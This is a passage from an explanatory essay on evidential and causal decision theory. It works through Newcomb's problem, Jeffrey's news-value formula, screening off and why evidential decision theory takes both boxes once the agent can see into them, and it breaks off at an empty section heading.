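# News value in evidential decision theory and the objection from what the agent already knows

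## Newcomb's problem and two rules for choosing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, anyone or anything that makes choices, should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. Most decision theorists start by advising the agent to score each available act by how well things are likely to go, then take the act with the best score. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are two ways of working out the score. They give the same answer for nearly all everyday choices, but different answers in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes and a predictor, where an agent that follows EDT leaves behind $1,000 that an agent that follows CDT takes.

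### Acts, states and outcomes

Someone about to go on a long walk can take an umbrella or leave it at home. (The example and its numbers are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.) These are the walker's two possible acts. Rain is a state, a fact that affects how the walk turns out but that the walker's act does not cause. An act and a state together produce an outcome. For example, a walker who leaves the umbrella at home gets wet if it rains, but otherwise stays dry and has both hands free.

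Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. For a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, getting wet might have a utility of 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and staying dry without one 10. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it scores 5 in any weather, so the walker should take it. Each score is an expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

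Conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Suppose the sky is dark on 50% of mornings, and on 45% of all mornings it is dark and rain follows. Then the probability of rain given a dark sky is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. In general, the probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and is defined this way only if P(A) is above zero.

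A conditional probability measures evidence, which need not be a cause. A neighbour who sees the walker leaving with an umbrella has some reason to expect rain, even though the umbrella does not cause it. EDT and CDT differ over whether an agent should treat its own act as the neighbour does, as evidence about the existing state of the world. This difference often does not affect the scores. If the act is no evidence about the state, so that rain is 60% likely given either choice, both rules use the same probabilities and give the same scores.

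### The two boxes

In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice. If she expected one-boxing, she put the million in the closed box, and if she expected two-boxing, she left it empty. She is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. The agent knows all of this, and the contents of the boxes are fixed before it chooses.

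| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick at a cocktail party, through the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal, and Nozick's 1969 paper started philosophers arguing about it. Nozick restated it in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). In his version, the agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but Nozick gives no percentage for her accuracy. She also leaves the closed box empty if she foresees that the agent will let a random event decide. Later presentations, such as Schmidtz and Wright's *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), put the $1,000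 in a transparent box, so that the agent can see what it would be giving up.

The words "whichever way the agent chooses" mean that of every 100 agents who one-box, 99 find the million, and of every 100 who two-box, one does. A high overall success rate would not guarantee this. Slate points out that readers of *Scientific American* favoured one-boxing by five to two, so anyone could predict their choices with better than 70% accuracy by forecasting one-boxing every time. But that predictor would fill the box for everybody, including two-boxers, so one-boxing would be no sign of a full box, and even an agent that follows EDT would take both.

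A third way to state accuracy, easily confused with the one used here, is as the share of the predictor's forecasts that come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the problem this way, with a share of 90%. If she forecasts one-boxing for only 10 agents in 100, nine of those 10 one-box, and so do nine of the 90 she expected to two-box. Only half of these 18 one-boxers find the million. An agent following EDT would still one-box on those odds, but the arithmetic is different. In what follows, the 99% is always the chance that the forecast was right given the act.

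### What each rule makes of the boxes

An agent that follows EDT scores an act by the average value of the world given that it performs the act. The essay *Can you control the past?* glosses the rule informally: pick whichever act you would be happiest to learn you had picked. (Richard Jeffrey gave it its formal theory, in which the score measures how good the news of the act would be.) One-boxing makes a full box 99% likely, and two-boxing makes it 1% likely, "makes" here meaning only that these are the probabilities given the act. So:

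One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000. This calculation treats dollars as utilities, which assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each extra thousand dollars is worth as much to the agent as the first. Few people value money this way, but the assumption keeps the numbers readable. EDT would still favour one-boxing for an agent that valued money by its square root, with one-boxing scoring 990 and two-boxing about 41.

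The predictor can be far less accurate than 99% without changing EDT's recommendation. Gardner's correspondents worked out the break-even point. If she is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing has an expected payoff of *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000 + *q* × $1,000. The two are equal at *q* = 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss, and EDT favours taking only the closed box at any higher *q*.

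An agent that follows CDT scores an act by what the act can be expected to bring about. Nothing it does now can put money into the closed box or take money out. So it starts with whatever probability it gives to the box being full, call it *p*, and uses that same *p* for both acts:

One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000.

Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the value of *p*. *Can you control the past?* uses the example of *p* = 1%, which gives $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. At *p* = 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000. CDT does not need to assume linear utility here, only that the agent prefers more money to less.

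An agent that is practically certain it will two-box thinks the closed box is about 1% likely to be full. For this agent, EDT and CDT both value two-boxing at $11,000. They differ only over one-boxing, the act it does not expect to perform, which EDT values at $990,000 and CDT at $10,000. One-boxers take home $990,000 on average, whereas this agent would average $10,000 by one-boxing if the chance of a full box stayed at 1%. Defenders of EDT find the $10,000 figure bizarre, since no one who knows the predictor's record expects one-boxing to bring in that amount. Defenders of CDT reply that the $990,000 figure credits one-boxing with a million dollars that it did not cause to be in the box.

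### Why the arithmetic does not settle it

The case for two-boxing does not really need probabilities. An act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every state. The table shows that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, because it pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is in the box.

Dominance can mislead, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. She overlooks that studying changes how likely she is to pass. (Passing is not a state in the sense used above, because her act helps to cause it.) One possible lesson is that dominance is safe only if the probabilities of the columns are the same whichever act the agent performs. In Newcomb's problem they are not, and many of the people who wrote to Gardner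 rejected the dominance argument for that reason.

Nozick had considered and rejected that restriction in his original paper. In the column he explained why with the example of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease. The gene for it also disposes people to scholarly life, and any child of that man has the gene. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and somewhat prefers the academic life. But becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the son gives up the life he prefers without changing who his father was. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the state, not just whether it changes the agent's estimate of the state.

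He cautioned that a clear case does not settle an unclear one that resembles it, since whatever makes the second case unclear may also be a reason to decide it differently. Unlike the baseball story, Newcomb's problem includes a long record of people who made the choice and got paid. Nearly all the one-boxers left with a million, and nearly all the two-boxers left with a thousand. If the only aim is money, it is fair to ask what besides this record could show which choice is better.

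Two-boxers answer that the two groups never had the same choice to make. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compare the record to a machine with one button marked "blonde" and another marked "dark". The machine pays people for pressing the button that matches their hair, a million for blondes and a thousand for everyone else. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but that gives a dark-haired person no reason to press it. The comparison is good up to a point, but an agent at the machine already knows its hair colour, while an agent in front of the closed box doesn't know which group it belongs to until it chooses.

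Opinion has stayed divided. According to Gardner's column, 89 of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* would one-box and 37 would two-box, while the rest proposed to cheat or thought the set-up impossible. But in a 2009 survey cited in *Can you control the past?*, 31% of professional philosophers chose two-boxing, 21% one-boxing and 47% "other". Newcomb was a one-boxer, while Nozick began as a lukewarm two-boxer and by the 1990s thought that both arguments deserved some weight. His reason, as Slate reports it, was that even firm two-boxers would leave the open box behind if it held only $1, and most one-boxers would take it if it held $900,000. If Nozick was right, few people follow either rule consistently, because with a 99% predictor CDT still favours taking both boxes when the open box holds $1, and EDT still favours one-boxing when it holds $900,000, by an expected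 $990,000 to $910,000.

Two-boxers have one more argument. Suppose the back of the closed box is glass and a friend sitting behind it can see inside. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she wants the agent to take both boxes. The agent knows this without asking her, so two-boxers conclude that it should do what its better-informed friend would advise. Nozick put a version of this argument to the letter-writers, with someone staring into the box for a week before the choice. An agent that follows EDT can resist the argument. It still does not know what is in the box, and its choice is still strong evidence about the contents, so one-boxing still scores $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

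But those scores depend on the agent not seeing what is in the box. One-boxing's entire $979,000 advantage comes from what the act indicates about those contents. What does EDT recommend if the agent sees, before choosing, whether the box holds the million or is empty?

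## How evidential decision theory scores an act as news

An agent that follows EDT and can see into the closed box takes both boxes, whether the closed box is full or empty. Before looking, the same agent would have taken only the closed box and left the $1,000. The agent follows the same rule both times, but its choice changes because how good the news of an act is depends on what the agent already knows.

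"News" is a loose word, but EDT scores each act with a number. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey explained how to calculate that number in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

### Jeffrey's formula

A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". In Jeffrey's theory, agents have preferences among propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. In a later chapter, *Decision*, he points out that the same ranking can include propositions the agent cannot affect. For example, someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they cannot control the weather.

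Most propositions could be true in several ways. Rain tomorrow might be a shower or a flood, and how bad the news of rain is depends on how likely each of these is if it rains at all. So Jeffrey took the desirability of a proposition, which is its news value, to be the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability given that proposition. Suppose that exactly one of the states S₁, S₂ and so on is true. Then the news value V of an act A is:

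V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × V(A and S₂) + …

Here V(A and S₁) is the value of performing A when S₁ is true.

The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* give numbers for the case of the student who is considering not studying, which would be more fun. The table shows her utilities, with the probability of each result given the act in brackets.

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
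| Studies | 1 (90%) | −8 (10%) |
| Does not study | 5 (20%) | −2 (80%) |

Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1.

Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

Not studying is better in both columns, but EDT still favours studying, because studying makes the better column much more likely.

Jeffrey's formula works even though passing is not strictly a state. It gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possibilities, as long as exactly one of them is true. It also doesn't require the probability of a state to be independent of the act, although *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory*, a post for beginners, defines states that way. One reader objected that "the box is full" would then not count as a state in Newcomb's problem, because it is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

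EDT's rule for scoring acts doesn't mention causes either. The lecture notes present this as an advantage, because conditional probability has a clear definition and causation arguably doesn't. Bertrand Russell wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause" altogether. Critics of EDT think the omission of causes is what is wrong with the theory.

### "You make the news"

According to Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey that Jeffrey's formula measures the value of news. V(A) is how well the agent would expect things to go after learning only that A is true.

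An agent that prefers one piece of news to another usually can't affect which one it gets. Someone who hopes for sun can only wait for the forecast. But when the news is about the agent's own act, the agent decides which report will be true. An agent that would rather hear "I one-box" than "I two-box" can make the first report true by one-boxing. Jeffrey concluded that there is no real difference between preferring an act as a news item and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news".

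To score its own act as news, the agent has to look at the act from outside, as the neighbour looked at the walker with the umbrella. Ahmed (2021) defends this approach in *Evidential Decision Theory* as a way of thinking about what decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, quotes Jeffrey's remark to reject it. Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem is a game show with $10,000 behind one door, either $1,000,000 or nothing behind the other, and predictions that are only 51% reliable. The news value of opening the million-dollar door alone is 0.51 × $1,000,000 = $510,000. The news value of opening both is 0.49 × $1,010,000 + 0.51 × $10,000 = $500,000. So a contestant should be glad to learn that they had opened only the million-dollar door and sorry to learn that they had opened both. Gallow accepts this but says the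 contestant should open both anyway, and be sorry about it, because opening the $10,000 door adds $10,000 whatever is behind the other.

Anyone who accepts the case for one-boxing will also think it worth giving up a certain $10,000 for a probability of $1 million that is two percentage points higher, since the difference is worth $20,000 in expectation. EDT's advice looks worse here than in the usual version because the predictor is weak.

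According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest news value is not always the best choice. Jeffrey tried adding a test called ratifiability, which an act passes if it is still the best one assuming the agent has chosen it. In *Decision*, he argues instead that Newcomb problems are not genuine decisions. His main example is a smoker who believes that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would be good news about the gene. But if the gene has already fixed the odds of quitting, Jeffrey thinks the smoker is mostly finding out what they are going to do, not deciding it.

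Jeffrey can keep his remark that preferring an act as news amounts to choosing it if he limits it to cases where the agent really does make the news true, which the smoker doesn't. This is more convincing for smokers, many of whom have "quit" several times, than for the boxes. Jeffrey admits that an agent in front of two boxes can surely reach for one or both. He compares the puzzle to Escher's endless staircase, in which every step looks fine but the whole is impossible.

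### The value of the news, or the gain

Even if the agent makes the news, "the news that I one-box" is ambiguous in three ways. The agent might score the news by the value it expects the world to have on hearing it, or by how much that value exceeds what it had expected before. It might use its current beliefs or those it had before some observation. The news might be about one act or a whole policy. Jeffrey does not divide the question this way, but the division is useful because only some of these choices affect which act ranks highest.

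An agent in Newcomb's problem that thinks it is as likely to one-box as to two-box expects $500,500, halfway between the $990,000 it would expect on learning that it one-boxes and the $11,000 it would expect on learning that it two-boxes. The value of the world given the news that it one-boxes is $990,000, but the gain from that news is only $489,500. The news that it two-boxes brings a loss of the same size.

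Ordinary talk about good and bad news fits the gain better. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of someone who is almost certain to survive the day. News that they will survive is hardly exciting, but news that they won't would be devastating. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore follow Jeffrey in giving a value of zero to any tautology, a proposition that has to be true, such as "it will rain or it won't". Nobody learns anything from a tautology, so it is a natural neutral point. A proposition also has a value of zero once the agent is certain of it. Jeffrey found a similar thought in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have.

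None of this affects the agent's choice, because the agent subtracts the same number from the score of every act. If it is 99% sure that it will two-box, it expects $20,790. One-boxing is then a gain of $969,210 and two-boxing is a loss of $9,790, so the difference between them is still $979,000.

But the choice of scale has caused arguments elsewhere. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues against the assumption that a proposition is equally desirable whether or not it is true. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that the dispute is like arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit. He imagines two equally likely worlds, worth 1 and −1, and an agent that learns it is in the worse one. That world is still worth −1 if the scale stays fixed, but it is worth 0 if the zero moves to what the agent now expects.

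Schwarz's point seems right, and the two scales suit different purposes. Suppose someone values two independent goods at $5 each and is already sure of getting one of them. They should pay $5 for the other, not $10, so the gain is a better guide to what they would pay. The full value of $10 measures how happy they would be to end up with both. Gallow uses the full value and Bradley and Stefánsson use the gain, and an agent can rank its acts by either, as long as it uses the same scale for every act.

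### Beliefs before or after an observation

The formula uses the agent's own beliefs, so the ranking of acts can change when those beliefs change. Suppose the student learns that the examiner is going to pass everyone. Her utilities are the same as before, but she is now certain to pass whatever she does. Studying is now worth 1 and not studying is worth 5, so EDT ranks not studying higher. Studying would still score higher on her earlier beliefs, by 0.1 to −0.6, but nobody would advise her to act on beliefs she has since revised.

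Standard EDT uses the agent's beliefs at the time of choosing. In *Decision*, Jeffrey calls the probabilities in his formula "prior", and he explains that he means prior to deciding which act to perform. They therefore take into account whatever the agent has seen by then, including the contents of a box.

The old beliefs are harder to dismiss as irrelevant when they recommended one-boxing. An agent that sees a full box but still acts on what it believed before looking will take only that box, and such agents tend to find full boxes. Still, it would be strange to defend one-boxing by saying that the agent should pretend not to have looked. A more promising defence also changes what the news is about.

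### A single act or a whole policy

The policy "study unless the examiner is passing everyone" is also a proposition, so the formula can give it a score. *Decision* describes something close to a policy, which Jeffrey calls a mixed option: doing one thing if some proposition C is true and another if it is false. An agent that chooses a mixed option becomes nearly certain that it will do the first thing given C and the second given not-C. It can't be fully certain, because it might be wrong about C, bungle the act or change its mind. But Jeffrey does not suggest that an agent that already knows whether C is true should go back to scoring policies.

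It would make no difference if the student scored policies instead of acts. Her policy is no evidence about what the examiner will do, so the best policy is the one that picks the best act after each thing she might hear. The two ways of scoring can disagree only if the policy is evidence about what the agent will observe.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box is made of glass and the predictor forecasts what the agent will do when it sees inside. Suppose the agent will either take one box whatever it sees or take both whatever it sees, and the predictor is 99% accurate either way. The news that the agent has the one-boxing policy is worth $990,000, and the news that it has the two-boxing policy is worth $11,000. But if the agent has already seen the million, the news that it takes both boxes is worth $1,000 more than the news that it takes one.

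Standard EDT scores each act individually. Jeffrey, Gallow and the lecture notes all define it this way, and scoring policies instead is a proposed change to the theory. So critics are right that standard EDT two-boxes after seeing the million.

### Good news about the world and good news about the act

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of an earlier book by Ahmed, Weirich (2015) describes the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory as a choice between good effects and good news. Gallow thinks this is too simple, because some news about the world is also news about how much good an act would do.

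To explain this, Gallow splits the formula in two. Let K stand for the facts that the act does not cause, and C for the facts that it helps to cause. Then:

V(A) = the sum, over every K, of P(K | A) × V(A and K)

V(A and K) = the sum, over every C, of P(C | A and K) × V(A and K and C)

The second line covers what the act is likely to cause if K is true, while the term P(K | A) in the first line reflects what the act indicates about K. CDT replaces P(K | A) with P(K), so it gives a full box the same probability for both acts. Causal decision theorists say that an agent that keeps P(K | A) is "managing the news", choosing acts for the comfort they bring even when they don't improve anything.

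Gallow agrees with them about the boxes. One-boxing is good news about what the world has provided, since it indicates a full box. But it is no news about how much good either act would do, because taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever is there. In other problems, the act does bring news of this kind, and Gallow thinks CDT is wrong to ignore it.

In the problem called Death in Damascus, an agent has to travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is already waiting in the city he predicted the agent would choose. The agent dies if it goes to that city and lives otherwise. Death leans towards guessing Damascus. The probability that the agent meets him is 90% given that it goes to Damascus and 60% given that it goes to Aleppo. If living is worth 10 and dying is worth 0, the news value of going to Aleppo is 4 and that of going to Damascus is 1, so EDT recommends Aleppo.

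CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects to do. If *a* is the agent's probability of going to Aleppo, CDT scores Aleppo at 9 − 5*a* and Damascus at 1 + 5*a*, so it recommends Aleppo while *a* is below 80%. But an agent that follows this advice becomes more confident of going to Aleppo, and so more confident that Death is waiting there. Once *a* passes 80%, CDT recommends Damascus.

Going to Damascus is bad news about the trip itself, because it indicates that Aleppo would have been safer. An agent that goes to Damascus should expect to do worse than it would have done in Aleppo, by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. An agent that goes to Aleppo should also expect to do worse than it would have done in Damascus, but only by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Gallow's revision of CDT has the agent choose based on news about how much better or worse the act would make things, and ignore news about how good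 things already were. It therefore recommends going to Aleppo, as EDT does, but still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does.

Gallow concedes that in some unusual cases the revised rule recommends an act that would do less good than an alternative in every state, which is the objection two-boxers make to one-boxing. The rule still shows that one can reject EDT's answer in Newcomb's problem without ignoring everything an act indicates. Once the agent can see into the closed box, the act gives no more news about what the world has provided, so EDT, CDT and Gallow's rule all recommend taking the extra $1,000.

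### Judging an act after the event

A reader of *Can you control the past?* raised a puzzle about good news that arrives after the act. Suppose someone looks up the ancient Egyptians and learns the good news that they were better off than expected. If acts that bring good news are good according to EDT, then reading about the Egyptians seems, in hindsight, to have been a good act.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote the essay, replied with a numerical example. Before reading, the person thinks there is a 50% chance that the Egyptians' welfare was 0 and a 50% chance that it was 10, so they expect 5. Deciding to read is no evidence either way, so the expected welfare is 5 whether or not they read, and reading has no advantage. Then they read and learn that it was 10. Their estimate has risen by 5, but Carlsmith denies that reading was therefore worth 5. He argues that an evaluation after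 the event has to take what the person learned as given, and that learning about the Egyptians' welfare did no good because it was 10 either way.

The extra 5 comes from mixing two sets of beliefs. Whether or not the person reads, the Egyptians' expected welfare is 5 by the earlier beliefs and 10 by the later ones. Reading looks better only if it is scored with the later beliefs and not reading is scored with the earlier ones. The puzzle also conflates the news that someone reads an article with the news in the article. EDT scores the act by the news that the person reads, which gives no information about Egypt.

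But a response in the same discussion pointed out that Carlsmith's reply has a consequence an EDT agent may not like. Taking the past as given sounds a lot like CDT. Suppose an agent one-boxes and finds the million in the closed box. Given that the box was full, taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more. So one-boxing was the worse act by Carlsmith's test, even though EDT recommended it beforehand.

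Another part of the same response is that the comparison leaves out how the agent's choice is correlated with the contents of the box. If the box was full, the agent was very unlikely to two-box, since the predictor would probably have foreseen it. This is true, and it explains why so few two-boxers find $1,000,000, but an agent facing a full box would still get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one.

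The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because they rest on different beliefs. An agent that opens the box only after choosing reaches the later verdict too late to change its choice. But if it sees the million while it can still choose, it acts on the later verdict.

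## Why the act tells the agent nothing about a box it can see

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the amounts are the same as before, but the box that may hold the million is see-through too, so the agent sees what is in it before choosing. In the version given in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor put the million in that box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box upon seeing it there.

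The idea has been around for decades. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces it to Gibbard and Harper, who in 1981 described someone who takes the contents of the closed box, finds out what they are, and only then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the version with two transparent boxes to Drescher in 2006. (Some older work uses the word differently. As Greene notes, when Parfit, Gauthier and Broome write about "transparency", they mean that others can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.)

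The predictor is still 99% accurate, but she now predicts what the agent would do if it saw a full box. If the agent finds the box empty, nobody can check her prediction. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an encyclopedia-style entry, adds that some people who saw an empty box were indignant. Given the predictor's record in the cases that can be checked, they were probably wrong about what they would have done with a full one.

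### Why the rule has to name what the agent sees

Under the original rule, the predictor fills the box if she expects the agent to one-box. The forum post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that an agent that can see the contents has four policies to choose from instead of two, which complicates this rule. The table shows what a predictor who never makes mistakes would have to do with each policy.

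| Agent's policy | Rule: fill if it will one-box | Rule: fill if it would one-box on seeing a full box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it sees | Full | Full |
| Two-box whatever it sees | Empty | Empty |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | Either is correct | Full |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | Neither is correct | Empty |

The predictor can't follow the original rule with the agent in the last row. If she fills the box, the agent takes both boxes, so she should have left it empty. If she leaves it empty, the agent takes only that box, so she should have filled it. Being better at predicting people wouldn't help her. The problem in the third row is milder. She turns out to be right whatever she does, so the rule doesn't tell her whether to fill the box.

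MacDermott and colleagues point out that the problem does not come from causation. The agent in the last row one-boxes only when the box is empty, so it also falsifies the purely statistical claim that 99% of one-boxers have a full box in front of them and 99% of two-boxers an empty one. Some philosophers respond by banning such policies. It is simpler to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do if it saw a full box. She can then treat this agent like any other. She predicts that it would take both boxes, so she leaves the box empty, and the agent then takes only the empty box.

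### From the sight of the box to the scores

Suppose the agent sees the million in the box and has no doubt about what it sees. EDT uses the agent's current beliefs, so the probability that the box is full is 1.

The agent then works out the probability given each act. Every case in which it sees a full box and one-boxes is a case in which the box is full, and so is every case in which it sees a full box and two-boxes. The probability stays at 1 for both acts, and the news values are:

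One-boxing: 1 × $1,000,000 + 0 × $0 = $1,000,000.

Two-boxing: 1 × $1,001,000 + 0 × $1,000 = $1,001,000.

If it sees an empty box instead, the probability that the box is full is 0 for both acts:

One-boxing: 0 × $1,000,000 + 1 × $0 = $0.

Two-boxing: 0 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,000.

EDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 in both cases. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* gives the same four values. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the two values for a full box and add that the agent must not have started out certain that it would one-box, since EDT can't score an act with zero probability.

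Counting agents makes it easier to see what happened to the advantage of one-boxing. Suppose 10,000 agents face the problem, and half of them would one-box if they saw a full box.

| | See a full box | See an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Would one-box on seeing a full box | 4,950 | 50 |
| Would two-box on seeing a full box | 50 | 4,950 |

To someone who can't see the boxes, learning that an agent is in the top row would be very good news, since 99% of the agents there have a million in front of them. But an agent that has seen a full box already knows that it is in the left-hand column. All 5,000 agents in that column have the million; 4,950 of them leave with $1,000,000 and 50 leave with $1,001,000. The agent's choice reveals which row it is in, but this gives it no further evidence about what is in the box.

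### Screening off

Statisticians and philosophers have a term for this. A fact screens off an act from a state when, once the agent knows the fact, the act gives no further evidence about the state. In symbols, a fact E screens off the acts from a state S if, for every act A that is open to the agent:

P(S | A and E) = P(S | E)

In the transparent Newcomb problem, S is the box being full and E is what the agent sees. Both sides of the equation are 1 if the agent sees the million and 0 if it sees an empty box. Further evidence cannot change a probability that is already 1 or 0.

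The fact doesn't have to settle what the state is. Wells uses the term for a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer looks at the agent and puts a million in a closed box if he judges that the agent's eyes are blue. Suppose that people who one-box in Bluecomb tend to have blue eyes. A stranger who hasn't seen the agent's face could then treat one-boxing as evidence of blue eyes, and so of a full box, but the agent can't, because it already knows its own eye colour. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, even though the agent hasn't seen inside the closed one.

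Screening off removes the act's evidence about one particular thing, and the act can still be evidence about others. An agent that two-boxes in front of a full box has proved the predictor wrong. Arbital, where the predictor goes by the name of Omega, imagines how the agent would take the news that it two-boxes. It would conclude "Omega made its first mistake!" and not that its eyes were deceiving it and the box was really empty. For two-boxing to be bad news about the money, the agent would have to find the second explanation at least somewhat believable. (That is a matter of how far it trusts its eyes compared with how far it trusts the predictor, and an infallible predictor would make the comparison harder.)

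The agent can learn a lot from its act about how good the predictor is. Suppose the agent initially thinks the predictor is equally likely to be 99% or 90% accurate. The less accurate predictor is ten times as likely to fill the box for a two-boxer by mistake. So if the agent sees a full box and two-boxes, the probability that the predictor is 99% accurate falls from 50% to about 9%. An agent that only wants the money in the boxes has no reason to care about this, but if it had also bet on the predictor's accuracy, EDT would count the bet in the news value of each act.

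Seeing what is in the box also gives the agent evidence about what it will do. Suppose an agent is 99% sure, before looking, that it would two-box on seeing a full box. If it then sees the million, either it will two-box and the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, was wrong, or it will one-box and she was right. These explanations are equally likely, because 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99. Seeing the money should therefore cut its confidence that it will two-box from 99% to 50%, at least until it works out its scores. But the scores stay at $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing however likely the agent thinks it is to take both boxes, as long as it hasn't ruled either act out.

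Arbital describes a way to make money from this, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. The agent has until the end of the day to choose, and resolves to one-box if and only if the S&P 500 share index goes up. Because the predictor is an excellent forecaster, a full box is then strong evidence that the index will rise, and the agent can borrow heavily to bet on it. But the trick works only if the agent will stick to the plan. Once the market has closed and the bet has paid off, an agent that follows EDT would take the extra $1,000 as well. The predictor would foresee this, so unless the agent could bind itself to the plan, she would leave the box empty whatever the market would do.

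### Where the observation blocks the path

MacDermott and colleagues reach the same result with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph of the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent's decision and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. The agent's policy has one arrow to the decision and another to the predictor's way of forecasting, which has an arrow to the prediction.

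This gives two paths from the decision to the payoff. One is the direct arrow, because taking both boxes adds $1,000. The other, called a backdoor path, runs backwards from the decision to the policy that produced it, then forwards through the predictor's forecasting method to the prediction and the payoff. The decision causes nothing along the backdoor path, but it is evidence about everything on it. If the agent one-boxes, it probably has a one-boxing policy, so the predictor probably forecast one-boxing and the box is probably full. EDT counts both paths. In the ordinary problem, the backdoor path favours one-boxing by $980,000, because one-boxing raises the probability of a million dollars from 1% to 99%, while the direct path favours two-boxing by $1,000.

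The transparent version adds an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent can now respond to what it sees. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) leaves that arrow out of a model of the ordinary problem because an agent that doesn't know the prediction can't be influenced by it. Seeing the contents tells the agent what the prediction was, which blocks the backdoor path. The policy and the predictor's way of forecasting can affect what is in the box only through the prediction, so once the agent knows the prediction, learning more about what led to it can't change how much money it expects to find. The new arrow also opens a shorter path, from the decision back to the prediction and on to the payoff, but the observation blocks that too. Only the direct path from the decision to the payoff remains, and it gives two-boxing an extra $1,000.

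CDT gives the same advice for a different reason. It scores an act by cutting the arrows that lead into the decision, as if something outside the graph had set it. The act then gives no information about the policy, whether or not the agent has looked in the box. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing both before and after the agent looks, whereas EDT switches from one-boxing to two-boxing.

Greene explains why an agent following EDT switches to two-boxing after seeing a full box by asking what experiment would measure the value of an act. Under EDT, the experiment would compare the average returns of one-boxers and two-boxers, holding fixed only what the act gives no evidence about. In the ordinary problem the act is evidence about the prediction, so the experiment lets the prediction vary, and one-boxers average far more. By the same reasoning, an agent that has seen a full box should compare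 itself only with others that saw a full box, and among those the two-boxers did better.

At least one formal treatment disagrees. Di Lavore and Román's *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reports that EDT still one-boxes when both boxes are transparent. It represents decision problems as diagrams of random processes with constraints on them, and defines EDT as choosing the action that one would observe the agent to have taken in the best outcome. In its model of Newcomb's problem, the prediction has to match the action, so someone who learns only that the agent one-boxed can infer that the box was full. That is excellent news, but only to someone who has not seen the box. A strict match would also rule out two-boxing in front of a full box, which leaves that act without a score. The disagreement therefore seems to be over whether EDT should condition on what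 the agent has seen before it compares the acts, as the standard theory does.

### What a good predictor does with such an agent

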